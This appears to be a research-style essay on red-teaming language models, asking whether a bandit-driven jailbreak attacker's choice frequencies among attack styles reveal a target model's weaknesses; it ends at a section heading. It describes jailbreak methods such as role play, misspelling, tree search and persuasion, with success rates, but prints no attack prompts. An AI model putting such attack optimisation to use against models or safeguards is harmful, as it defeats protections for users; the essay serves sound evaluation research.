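# Attacker-side statistics as evidence of a language model's weaknesses

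## What an attack log records and what a weakness profile claims

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out where it misbehaves. The tester writes inputs meant to get something the model should refuse, such as help with fraud, and checks whether the model complies. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. People still do some of this by hand, but much of it is now automated, with one program writing the attacks and another judging whether the model's replies count as failures.

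The target is the model under test. The attacker is the person or program that writes the inputs, and it is adaptive if earlier results change what it tries next. The judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether an attack succeeded. For an adaptive attacker, the judge's verdict also serves as the reward. Many attackers choose from a list of attack styles, which are categories such as role play or misspelling that can be applied to any harmful request. The attack log records each attempt in order, with the judge's verdict.

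An adaptive attacker tends to drift toward whatever works, and some researchers treat that drift as information about the target. For instance, *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) calls the mix of styles its attacker selects a diagnostic tool for finding a model's particular vulnerabilities. This mix is an attacker-side statistic because it describes what the attacker did, whereas a weakness profile states how likely the target is to fail under each style. Inferring a profile from the mix takes several steps, and a very small log is enough to show most of them.

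### A log of ten attempts

Suppose an attacker has two styles, role play and misspelling, and a list of harmful requests, A to F. It tries each request at most twice and moves on as soon as an attempt succeeds. After trying each style once, it picks the style with the better success rate so far, but occasionally it picks at random. In the invented log below, the random pick is at attempt 9.

| Attempt | Request | Style | Verdict |
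|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | misspelling | failure |
| 2 | A | role play | success |
| 3 | B | role play | failure |
| 4 | B | role play | success |
| 5 | C | role play | failure |
| 6 | C | role play | failure |
| 7 | D | role play | success |
| 8 | E | role play | failure |
| 9 | E | misspelling | success |
| 10 | F | misspelling | success |

An attack log provides three kinds of statistics. Choices are what the attacker tried, outcomes are how often attempts succeeded, and effort is how many attempts each success took.

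| Statistic | Role play | Misspelling | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices: share of all attempts | 70% | 30% | role play |
| Outcomes: successes per try | 43% (3 of 7) | 67% (2 of 3) | misspelling |
| Effort: tries up to the style's first success | 1 | 2 | role play |

The attacker favored role play because of its first two attempts. It tried misspelling once and failed, which left that technique with a success rate of zero. Its one attempt at role play succeeded, so role play's rate would stay above zero however many times it failed later. After that, the attacker would try misspelling again only when it picked a technique at random.

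That doesn't show that misspelling is the better style, because ten attempts are far too few and the attacker tried the two styles on different sets of requests. The attacker used only role play on request C, which may be hard. On A and E, the only requests where the attacker tried both styles, each succeeded once.

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, is also ambiguous because it can be calculated over attempts or requests. Five of the ten attempts worked, which gives 50%, but five of the six requests succeeded within two tries, which gives 83%. Researchers publish both kinds of figure as ASR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) define ASR over requests and count a request as successful if any of its attempts succeeds, a variant usually written ASR@k for k attempts. They also note that a single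 success proves a vulnerability exists but doesn't show how consistently the attack works or what resources it takes.

Accounting for the number of calls to the target can change how attacks rank in published data too. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that ASR counts an immediate success the same as one that took hundreds of calls. Their score subtracts a penalty from each success, 0.2 × (K/N)², where K is the number of extra calls and N the maximum allowed. Against the model Mistral-7B, an attack that keeps revising its prompt based on the target's replies had an ASR of 31%, and a single persuasive rewrite had 25%. With the penalty, the revising attack drops to 24.8% and falls just behind. Its runs used all 20 iterations allowed, so it lost a fifth of its score, the most the formula permits. The reversal is fragile, because a penalty weight of 0.19 would have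 kept the revising attack ahead.

### What the profile asserts

A weakness profile can be written as a list of probabilities, one for each attack style a:

w(a) = Pr[ s( L( T(a, P) ), P ) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

Here P is a harmful request and D is the distribution it comes from. T(a, P) is the prompt the attacker produces when it puts P into style a, and L is the target's reply, which usually varies between runs. The success criterion s is 1 if the reply really is a failure for that request and 0 otherwise. Restricting D to one topic at a time gives a profile of topics instead of styles.

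The formula includes the attacker, the requests and the criterion, so a target has a different profile for each combination of them. The claim "this model is weak to role play" is therefore incomplete without all three.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes close to a full profile of this kind. The study attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The last two rows below exclude attempts where the target returned an empty reply.

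| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search using the target's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed obfuscation templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Comparing rows within a column can mislead because an attempt means different things in different rows. In a tree-search row, it is an entire search on one request, up to three levels deep, while in a persuasion row it is a single reframing with no feedback. The gap between 8.52% and 3.00% for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects differences in both style and the number of chances.

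### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use measurement theory from the social sciences to explain when two ASRs can be meaningfully compared. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, had already separated measurement into four levels: a loose background concept such as safety, a precise definition of that concept, an instrument for measuring it, and the resulting measurements. They argued that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument.

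For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues fill in the missing level with what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts: the true success criterion s, the distribution D of harmful requests, and the conditions C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. A tester never has s or D itself, and uses a judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of D.

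An estimand is the population quantity a study aims to measure, and an estimate is the value obtained from the study's data. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment is better also requires a claim about other patients and a judgment that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and price. Similarly, the 67% ASR for misspelling in the invented log is an estimate, and its estimand would be w(misspelling) if the three requests that misspelling was tried on were a random sample from D.

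Two conditions together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. One of them, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another would fail this condition, and Chouldechova and colleagues find the equivalent in a well-known jailbreak paper. It reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own method drew 392 replies per request and kept the most promising one, while the rival drew a single reply. With 392 draws, even a request that rarely works will usually work at least once.

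Measurement validity concerns whether each ASR measures what it is meant to measure. Poorly chosen prompts can undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak evaluation, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the ten prompts under political activities. The choice of judge can also undermine validity. Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.0% for translation attacks with a judge that checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a stricter model as the judge.

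Profiles by topic are hard to interpret even with a perfect judge, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of prompts across topics. In the comparison Chouldechova and colleagues use, a model may face a novice test on one subject and a graduate test on another. In Franco's results, tree search broke Opus 4.8 on 18.6% of child-safety requests and 11.4% of cybersecurity requests, but that difference may come from the prompts. The cybersecurity figures for the three models, 11.4%, 0.6% and 1.1%, come from the same requests, so prompt difficulty can't explain the differences between them. Comparing topics within one model makes sense if D reflects what users actually ask. The comparison then describes how often the model fails in use, and a high rate on a topic doesn't imply that the model is especially susceptible there.

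None of this applies to red teaming that only aims to show that a failure can happen. One verified failure is enough for that, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such work from their argument.

### Why choice frequencies sit further from the target

A success rate estimates a failure probability, though the estimate may be biased. A choice frequency is probably best read as an estimate of the share of attempts that this attacker, with this selection rule and budget, would give to a style over many runs of the whole attack. That share depends on both the attacker and the target.

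Several steps separate w(a) from the attacker's choice. The target's replies go to the judge, the judge's verdicts update the attacker's running estimates, and the selection rule uses those estimates to make the next pick. At attempt 8 of the invented log, the attacker's estimate for misspelling was still zero because the only attempt with it had failed. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies the general problem, using the example of someone who watches a friend play slot machines but never sees the payouts. The aim is to recover the friend's beliefs about the machines, which may differ from the true payouts. The paper argues that, without further information, a learner's actions can reveal nothing else about the rewards.

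Frequencies also lack a scale. They sum to one, so if a tester adds a third style and the attacker uses it at all, the share of at least one older style must fall, even though the target hasn't changed. Frequencies can also be nearly the same for very different targets. Suppose one model fails under role play 60% of the time and under misspelling 40% of the time, while a second fails 6% and 4% of the time. An attacker that eventually gives nearly all its attempts to the more successful style will end up with nearly the same frequencies against both. In the framework's terms, a choice frequency doesn't measure w(a), even without judge error, because its estimand is a different quantity.

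An attacker's choices still carry some information about the target if they depend on how it responded, since an attacker that learned nothing would choose the same way against every model. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved theorems based on this idea for bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. When such an algorithm abandons an arm, the timing is evidence of how bad that arm looked. They note that counting how often the algorithm chose each arm can be enough to rank the arms, but not to determine the size of the payoffs. For certain known algorithms, they could also recover the sizes from the order of the choices. How much information the choices carry depends on the selection rule, and Petriconi and colleagues show that it fades once the learner settles on a single arm.

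Even where an attacker's choices are informative, a red team that holds its own attack log may not need them. Guo and colleagues, like Petriconi and colleagues, assume an observer who can't see the rewards. The red team has the verdicts and can compute success rates from them directly, so the frequencies of the attacker's choices are useful to it only if they carry information that the verdicts lack.

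### Four claims under one name

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that anyone interpreting a score first state the intended inference, then the conditions under which it would be valid, and then the evidence for those conditions. This advice suits weakness profiles because people use them to support at least four different claims. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that a result may support several limited conclusions without supporting an argument that chains them together.

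The most modest claim identifies the style that works best on one model. It requires only that the w(a) be ranked correctly for one attacker and one set of requests. If choice frequencies can support any claim, they can probably support this one, provided the attacker tested every style adequately.

A claim about how two models differ requires the same estimand for both. An adaptive attacker sends different prompts to different targets, but that alone doesn't rule out a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison; a test for toxic speech, for example, has to use different words in English and in French. A change of attacker is harder to justify. Franco used one attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1, and so treats the result as a comparison of target-attacker pairs,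 where the direction of the difference is defensible but its size is uncertain.

A claim about how large a weakness is should be stated in some measure, such as the probability of failure or the effort needed to break the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "work factor" from computer security for the computation an adversary needs to break a system. It points out that two models can both have an ASR of 100% even though one takes ten times as much computation to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gap in human labour. For certain categories of request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. The share of attempts that use a given style doesn't measure probability of failure or effort, so a style that attackers favour could succeed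 half the time or once in a thousand tries.

The most ambitious claim is about what inside the model causes the weakness. Even a perfect profile can't establish this, because different mechanisms can produce the same failure rates. In Franco's figures, Fable 5 looks much more resistant to tree search than Opus 4.8, with a failure rate of 5.02% against 8.52%. But Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the attempts in the persuasion and tree-search campaigns, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that each model answered, the failure rates are 9.74% and 10.13%, so most of the apparent difference came from how often the models replied. Under persuasion, the gap stays large after the same correction. The log doesn't show why Fable 5 so often gave no reply, or whether its training or some filter around it was responsible.

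## How a bandit attacker arrives at its arm frequencies

An attacker that chooses repeatedly from a list of attack styles faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each style is an arm. In the basic version, which Slivkins sets out in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm picks one of K arms in each of T rounds and observes a reward for that arm only. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), which the algorithm doesn't know. The gap Δ(a) is the best arm's mean minus μ(a).

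In red teaming, an arm is usually an attack style, a round is one attempt, and the reward is the judge's verdict (1 for a successful attack, 0 otherwise), so μ(a) is the style's success rate according to the judge.

A bandit algorithm chooses arms to maximize reward rather than to measure each arm accurately. A tester who wanted equally good estimates for ten styles would try each equally often, but a bandit algorithm tries styles that seem to earn little reward only as often as its selection rule requires. That frequency differs greatly between the two rules that matter most here.

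### Epsilon-greedy

For each style, the algorithm keeps a count of attempts n(a) and an average reward Q(a). After an attempt with style a and verdict r, it updates both:

n(a) ← n(a) + 1

Q(a) ← Q(a) + (r − Q(a)) / n(a)

The second line recomputes the style's success rate so far. For the next attempt, the algorithm picks the style with the highest Q(a) with probability 1 − ε; otherwise it picks at random from all K styles. The attacker in the invented log of ten attempts worked this way.

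The attacker picks the current leading style with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other style with probability ε/K. With ten styles and ε = 0.1, that is 91% for the leader and 1% for each of the others. A style that succeeds almost as often as the leader gets the same 1% as a style that never succeeds. Slivkins calls this exploration non-adaptive because its schedule does not depend on the rewards.

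Over a whole run, the expected frequency of a style depends on ℓ(a), the share of attempts during which it held the lead:

f(a) = ε/K + (1 − ε) ℓ(a)

How often an epsilon-greedy attacker uses a style depends mostly on how long that style had the highest observed success rate. Success rates affect the frequency only through this ranking, and a lucky start, like role play's in the invented log, can keep a style ranked first for a long time.

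The random picks also never stop. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that with a constant ε, the total loss from picking worse arms grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The usual remedy is to lower ε over time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule, ε = K/(d²t) at round t, that keeps the loss logarithmic if d is smaller than the smallest gap. Performance degrades quickly when d isn't close to that gap, so a tester would need to know roughly how far apart the styles are before starting.

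### UCB

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. After trying every style once, the algorithm gives each one a score and picks the highest:

U(a) = Q(a) + c √( ln t / n(a) )

Here t is the number of attempts so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks when the algorithm tries style a and slowly grows while it tries others. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) bounds the losses of this rule for c = √2.

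Suppose that after 100 attempts one style has succeeded in 15 of 30 tries and another in 3 of 10. The first scores 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 and the second 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26. UCB ranks the second higher despite its lower success rate because it has been tried fewer times. Epsilon-greedy would choose the second over the first only when picking at random.

Each attempt with a style lowers that style's bonus, so over a long run the styles' scores stay roughly equal. A style that succeeds less often than the best one must therefore have a larger bonus, which means it gets fewer attempts. As a result, UCB tries a style just behind the best more often than one far behind it.

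The table below shows a case with ten styles over 1,040 attempts, with c = √2 and ε = 0.1. One style has a higher success rate than the other nine, by the same margin over each. The UCB columns assume that measured success rates match the true ones, and the epsilon-greedy columns assume that the best style has the highest measured rate throughout.

| Margin of the best style | UCB, best style | UCB, each other style | Epsilon-greedy, best style | Epsilon-greedy, each other style |
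|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 70% | 3% | 91% | 1% |
| 20 points | 29% | 8% | 91% | 1% |
| 5 points | 13% | 10% | 91% | 1% |

The last row is optimistic for epsilon-greedy. Each trailing style would get about ten attempts, and a success rate measured on ten attempts is typically off by about 15 points. If the best style's true margin is 5 points, the algorithm could easily spend most of the run on one of the nine weaker styles, and its frequencies would favor that style as strongly as they would have favored the best one.

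UCB's frequencies depend on both the size of the margin and the length of the run, so the gaps can't be worked out from the frequencies alone. Against the same target, with a margin of 20 points, the best style would get 74% of the attempts instead of 29% if the run were ten times as long.

### Red-Bandit's ten experts

Red-Bandit (Ziakas and colleagues, released October 2025 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2026) applies both rules to language models. Its arms are ten experts, each a copy of Mistral-7B with a small set of extra weights trained for writing attacks in one style, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios.

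No target takes part in training the experts. Reinforcement learning rewards an expert when a safety classifier, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, rates the prompt it wrote as unsafe. The experts are therefore the same for every target, and the only thing that adapts during an attack is the choice among them. (An arm's success rate also depends on how well its expert writes, a problem of attacker skill.)

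During an attack, the bandit picks an expert, the expert turns a harmful request into a prompt, and the target replies. A smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard then judges the reply, and its verdict is the reward. This classifier may be weak. *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard models on human-labelled toxic and harmless text and measured 76% accuracy for the 1B version and 97% for the 8B version. For their headline success rates, Ziakas and colleagues instead count a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so the bandit's choices and the published success rates rest on different definitions of a successful attack.

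Ziakas and colleagues tabulate how often each policy picked each style against four target models, with up to ten attempts per request. From these frequencies, they conclude that the models have "distinct susceptibility patterns".

### Two policies against the same targets

The table gives a row for UCB and a row for epsilon-greedy against each target. If the frequencies described the target, the most-used style should at least be the same in both rows, but it is the same for only one of the four targets.

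| Target | UCB's most-used styles | Epsilon-greedy's most-used styles | Styles the paper's text names | Row that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | hypotheticals 17.2%, authority manipulation 16.9% | hypotheticals 75.7%, slang 10.4% | hypotheticals, authority manipulation | UCB |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | historical scenarios 34.7%, role play 14.0% | uncommon dialects 71.3%, hypotheticals 8.7% | uncommon dialects, hypotheticals | epsilon-greedy |
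| GPT-4o-mini | historical scenarios 22.7%, word play 11.2% | uncommon dialects 45.6%, historical scenarios 35.5% | none | none |
| GPT-4o | historical scenarios 23.7%, role play and word play 10.2% each | slang 45.8%, historical scenarios 24.3% | historical scenarios, role play | UCB |

The differences between epsilon-greedy and UCB are large. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, uncommon dialects made up 71.3% of epsilon-greedy's attempts and 10.3% of UCB's. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang most often by a wide margin, while under UCB slang tied for last place with 7.3%. Both algorithms used hypotheticals most often against Llama-3.1-8B, but under UCB hypotheticals led authority manipulation by at most three or four attempts.

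The last two columns matter for the claim that each model has its own pattern. The styles named in the text are the top two in the UCB row for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, with a tie for second place on GPT-4o, but the top two in the epsilon-greedy row for GPT-3.5-turbo. Ziakas and colleagues don't explain the switch. Under UCB, historical scenarios rank first and role play second for both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and historical scenarios also rank first for GPT-4o-mini. Under epsilon-greedy, uncommon dialects rank first for both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. So the contrast in the text between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o is between two selection rules as well as two models.

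The success rates may help explain why the policies disagree. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy relied heavily on dialects and broke 97.1% of the requests within ten attempts. UCB spread its attempts across styles and broke 98.1%, a difference of one request out of 104. Several styles probably work on this model at similar rates, in which case UCB would spread out and epsilon-greedy would stay with whichever style took the lead. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang for almost half its attempts and broke 85.6% of the requests, while UCB broke 93.3%.

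### Cells near one percent

Ziakas and colleagues set ε to 0.1, and with ten arms the random picks alone give each style about 1% of the attempts. Of the 40 epsilon-greedy cells in their table, 22 are at 1.5% or below. A share that low shows that the style rarely or never had the highest estimated reward. It doesn't show whether the style was second-best or worst, because epsilon-greedy picks both only at random and at the same rate.

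The most frequent arm may also not be the one the bandit favoured at the end of the run. Putting GPT-4o's row into the formula for f(a) suggests that slang led for about 50% of the run, historical scenarios for 26% and role play for 23%, but the table doesn't show when each one led. Slang could have led for the first half and then lost the lead for good.

The paper does not show how much the frequencies would vary from run to run. The appendix lists the values of ε and c, but neither it nor the main text gives the number of attempts behind each row, the number of repeats or any error bars. The test set has 104 requests, so ten attempts at each would make 1,040. One epsilon-greedy cell for GPT-4o is 0.2%, and a single attempt can round to 0.2% only in a run of more than 400. If that row comes from a single run on the test set, the run had between 400 and 1,040 attempts.

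The reported results seem likely to come from single runs. The paper gives 24 success rates for Red-Bandit on the six main targets, and 21 of them correspond to a whole number of requests out of 104, which averages over several runs usually wouldn't. Repeating each policy a few times would show whether epsilon-greedy favours uncommon dialects on GPT-3.5-turbo again or selects a different arm most often each time. Ziakas and colleagues acknowledge that with too few queries the bandit may not converge on the best expert, but they list this as a limit on the attack and don't apply it to the diagnosis.

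### A bandit with every arm measured

By contrast, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate of every arm separately. Its arms are 70 known jailbreaks, and its targets are 15 open-weight models. The bandit learns on 9,036 harmful requests and then attacks with another 1,239. One of the algorithms tested, EXP3, keeps a probability for each jailbreak, starting at 1/70, and shifts probability towards those that succeed. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with enough exploration, EXP3 concentrated on the jailbreak that had the highest success rate in the separate measurements.

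That is good evidence that a bandit's choices can identify the strongest arm. It took about 129 attempts per arm, and Shukla and colleagues found that success rose with the length of the exploration phase. Without that phase, success rates dropped significantly for algorithms that see only the chosen arm's reward. The researchers ran each attack with three random seeds and reported the spread in success rates, but two runs can succeed equally often while favouring different arms, as in the GPT-3.5-turbo rows.

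The order of the requests can mislead an attacker even when it tries every arm. Shukla and colleagues arranged the learning set so that its first 129 requests made a poor encoding attack look best against Llama-3.1-70B. An attacker that tested all 70 jailbreaks on those requests and kept the most successful one succeeded on 5.1% of the later ones. A bandit that learned from the whole set in the same order reached 67.2%.

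Some of their results are evidence against treating learned choices as specific to one model. They took the probabilities EXP3 had learned on one model and used them to attack another. Probabilities from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 87% on the 27-billion version, about 2 points less than learning on that model directly. Those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached between 83% and 91% on four Gemma models and a small distilled DeepSeek model. Choices that transfer this well probably reflect in large part which jailbreaks work on most models. OpenAI's open-weight models were an exception. On the 20-billion-parameter one, a bandit reached 49%, while a jailbreak that was among the strongest on average reached only 6%.

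### A neural bandit over millions of combinations

Epsilon-greedy and UCB need few enough arms to try them all. Adaptive Instruction Composition has about 670 million arms (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*). Each arm combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics, all from a public collection. An attacker model then turns the combination into a prompt.

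The bandit is contextual, so it predicts an arm's reward from the arm's features. For each attempt, it samples 500 combinations and feeds a numerical representation of their text to a small neural network, which predicts a reward for each combination and an uncertainty. The bandit then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution, with the predicted reward as the mean and the uncertainty as the variance, and picks the combination with the highest score. This is called Thompson sampling. Once a combination succeeds, the system blocks it from further use. How often the bandit chose an arm is therefore uninformative, so Zymet and colleagues look at how the successful requests and tactics cluster.

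A setting called λ scales the uncertainty. They ran a "subtle" bandit with λ = 1, which explores widely, and an "aggressive" one with a lower value. These are the results against Llama-3-70B after 10,000 attempts each:

| Selection | Success rate | Average similarity between successful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 8.8% | 0.146 |
| Subtle bandit, λ = 1 | 15.5% | 0.152 |
| Aggressive bandit, λ = 0.01 | 45.0% | 0.240 |

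The same target appears to have broad weaknesses under one setting and narrower ones under the other. Zymet and colleagues present λ as a way to trade diversity against success, which is sensible for building a training set. In a weakness profile, however, the tester's choice of λ partly determines how concentrated the successes are.

The aggressive bandit narrowed the range of requests but hardly narrowed the range of tactics. Against Mistral-7B, it used about 480 different tactics for every 500 successes, compared with about 500 for random combination. The researchers take this to suggest that the models have guardrails against certain classes of request but not necessarily against classes of tactic. That may be right, but the tactic reaches the target only through the attacker model. If the attacker model follows the tactic loosely, the choice of tactic would make little difference, whatever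 guardrails the target has.

The other conclusion comes from the subtle bandit, whose successes against Llama-3-70B fell into 14 topic clusters and nine families of tactics. Zymet and colleagues read this as the bandit adaptively concentrating on a wide range of vulnerabilities. However, these successes were about as spread out as those from random combination. Zymet and colleagues also note that the topics and tactics resemble those of the source collection, so the clusters may largely reflect what was in it.

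Their bandits also transferred between targets, though unevenly. An aggressive bandit trained on Llama-3-70B had a success rate of 55.5% on Mistral-7B, almost the same as one trained on Mistral-7B itself. On Llama-3-70B, the bandit trained on Mistral-7B had a success rate of 25.4%, compared with 45.0% for the one trained on Llama-3-70B.

### Choices over the course of a conversation

Ramesh and colleagues use epsilon-greedy for multi-turn attacks. The attack opens with a harmful request, and if the target refuses, the bandit picks one of seven categories of follow-up message, such as storytelling or an appeal to authority. Earlier turns stay in the conversation and affect each category's chance of success, so the categories don't have the fixed mean rewards that the basic bandit problem assumes.

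They plot how often the bandit chose each category at each step and say that this shows which categories a model "might be most susceptible to" at that point. Against Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reassurance about ethics was frequent in the early steps, and conflicting choices and context misdirection became more common later. Emotional engagement was less frequent than other categories, which they take as a sign that it might be less effective.

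Comparing these plots between models is difficult because Ramesh and colleagues tuned ε separately for each one, along with two weights in the reward. The reward is the judge's verdict minus a cost, which rises with the number of steps and with the share of random picks:

cost = w₁ ln(1 + t) + w₂ ln(1 + share of random picks)

The change over time could come from the algorithm rather than the target. The algorithm starts every category with an estimated value of 1/7. A failed attempt earns zero minus the cost, which lowers that category's estimate below 1/7, so the next greedy pick goes to an untried category. If the program breaks ties by list order, as many do, an attack that keeps failing will tend to try categories 1 to 7 in order against any model.

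Ramesh and colleagues report a pattern much like this. In early steps, category 1 was frequent on Llama-3.1-8B and category 2 on Llama-3.2-1B. In middle steps, categories 3 and 4 were frequent on Llama-3.2-3B, as was category 4 on Mistral-7B. In late steps, categories 5 and 7 were common across the models. The fit isn't perfect, since category 5 was also frequent early in the attack on Llama-3.2-1B. The published algorithm also doesn't specify how it breaks ties. Rerunning the attack with the categories in a different order would show how much of the pattern comes from the list order.

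## What can be inferred from the arms an attacker pulled

When a paper publishes how often an attacker used each style but not how often each style worked, readers have to infer the success rates from the attacker's choices. Guo and colleagues call this the inverse bandit problem. An observer sees which arm the algorithm picked in each round but not the rewards, and tries to estimate every arm's mean reward.

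An observer can infer only the gaps between the arms' success rates from an attacker's choices. If every style's success rate rose by ten points, the gaps would stay the same and a typical bandit would behave much the same. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the observer already knows the best arm's mean. Without that knowledge, even an observer who inferred the gaps perfectly couldn't distinguish a target that fails 70% and 50% of the time under two styles from one that fails 30% and 10% of the time.

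### A lower bound on the error

For any style a other than the best one, Guo and colleagues prove that

E| μ̂(a) − μ(a) | ≥ (1/16) × min( 1/√E[n(a)], 1 )

where μ̂(a) is the observer's estimate and E[n(a)] is the expected number of attempts with that style. The proof covers rewards of 0 or 1 and arms whose true means all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. On a single target, a lucky guess can be exactly right. But for every target there is another one such that no method can beat the bound on both.

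The bound is too loose to serve as a margin of error. After 100 attempts with a style, it is only 0.6 points, while the ordinary standard error of a 50% success rate is 5 points. Its square-root form is useful because it shows that halving the error takes four times as many attempts. The bound also holds for an observer who sees the rewards, so it applies to a red team with a complete log.

An efficient attacker's records contain little evidence about the styles it abandons. Under UCB, the number of attempts on a clearly worse style grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, so doubling that number means squaring the length, for example from a thousand attempts to a million. Halving the error in the style's estimated success rate takes four times as many attempts on it, which would lengthen the thousand-attempt run to about a trillion.

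Guo and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations with two arms. They varied how much the algorithm explored and found that the squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the reward the algorithm gave up by exploring.

The paper also simulates the choice of charging protocols for batteries, where an arm's reward is the battery's lifetime. One protocol gave similar lifetimes at low and high temperatures, but its estimate was more accurate at low temperatures. UCB tried it more often there because the rival protocols' lifetimes were closer to its own. By the same reasoning, a log would give a more accurate estimate of role play's success rate on a target where other styles work about as well than on one where the gap is larger, even if role play's own success rate were the same on both.

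### Why the selection rule matters

Some attackers' choices carry almost no information about the gaps. Guo and colleagues give the example of explore-then-commit, an algorithm that picks arms at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3) and uses the best-looking arm from then on. With ten styles, 1,040 attempts and a proportionality constant of 1, it makes about 103 random attempts and then uses the winner for the other 937. The winner's frequency is 91% and each other style's is about 1%, whether it won by two points or by sixty. An epsilon-greedy attacker with ε = 0.1 produces the same frequencies if its leader never changes.

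Estimating the gaps without using the details of the algorithm fails even when the choices do depend on the gaps. Many good bandit algorithms pull a worse arm with gap Δ(a) roughly ln T / Δ(a)² times, up to a constant. This suggests estimating the gap as C √( ln T / n(a) ), with the same C for every arm. Guo and colleagues show that the error of this estimator doesn't shrink to zero however long the run is, because the constant differs from arm to arm.

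They do find estimators that work when the observer knows the algorithm. The simpler one is for successive elimination, which tries all surviving arms in turn and drops an arm once its observed mean trails the leader's by 2√( 2 ln T / n ), where n is the number of attempts per surviving arm. When the algorithm drops an arm, the arm's observed gap must be close to that threshold. In a run of 1,040 attempts, a style dropped after 80 attempts was about 83 points behind the leader.

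The same formula shows that a short run can reveal little. The threshold stays above 100 points until each style has had 56 tries, so before then the attacker would keep even a style that never worked. If all ten styles remained at the end, with 104 tries each, the threshold would still be 73 points. So an elimination attacker would use all ten styles equally often on many targets where the styles' success rates differ greatly.

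UCB picks the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's observed mean plus an uncertainty bonus. When it switches from a worse arm back to the best one, the order of their scores has reversed, so the scores must have been nearly equal around that point. The difference between the observed means must therefore be close to the difference between the bonuses, which the observer can calculate from the number of attempts. Guo and colleagues use the last such switch for each arm and treat the most-used arm as the best one.

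They prove that the errors of both estimators come close to the lower bound, but only for runs with

T ≥ 64 ln T × Σ 1/Δ(a)²

where the sum covers every arm except the best. With ten styles, this requires about 4,900 attempts even if one style always works and the other nine never do. If the nine trail by 20 points, it requires about 174,000. Shorter runs can still give good estimates, but without the guarantee.

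An observer who knows that the algorithm is UCB but not the size of its bonus can still recover the gaps up to a common scale. The observer could infer, for example, that slang trails the best style by twice as much as role play does, but not how many points either trails by.

Using the wrong model of the attacker can be worse than ignoring its choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulated an observer that watched five choices among four arms. In one condition, the observer assumed that the chooser already knew the best arm and made occasional mistakes, when it was still learning. For three of the five learning algorithms, including epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, the observer's conclusions fit the true rewards worse than its starting assumption that every reward rate was equally likely. Assuming that an attacker's most-used style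 is the target's main weakness is much the same mistake.

Chan and colleagues also describe win-stay-lose-shift, a poor learner that repeats an arm after a success and switches to another at random after a failure. It never stops wasting attempts on bad arms, but each choice shows whether the previous attempt succeeded, so an observer could reconstruct nearly all the verdicts.

### Recovering the attacker's own estimates

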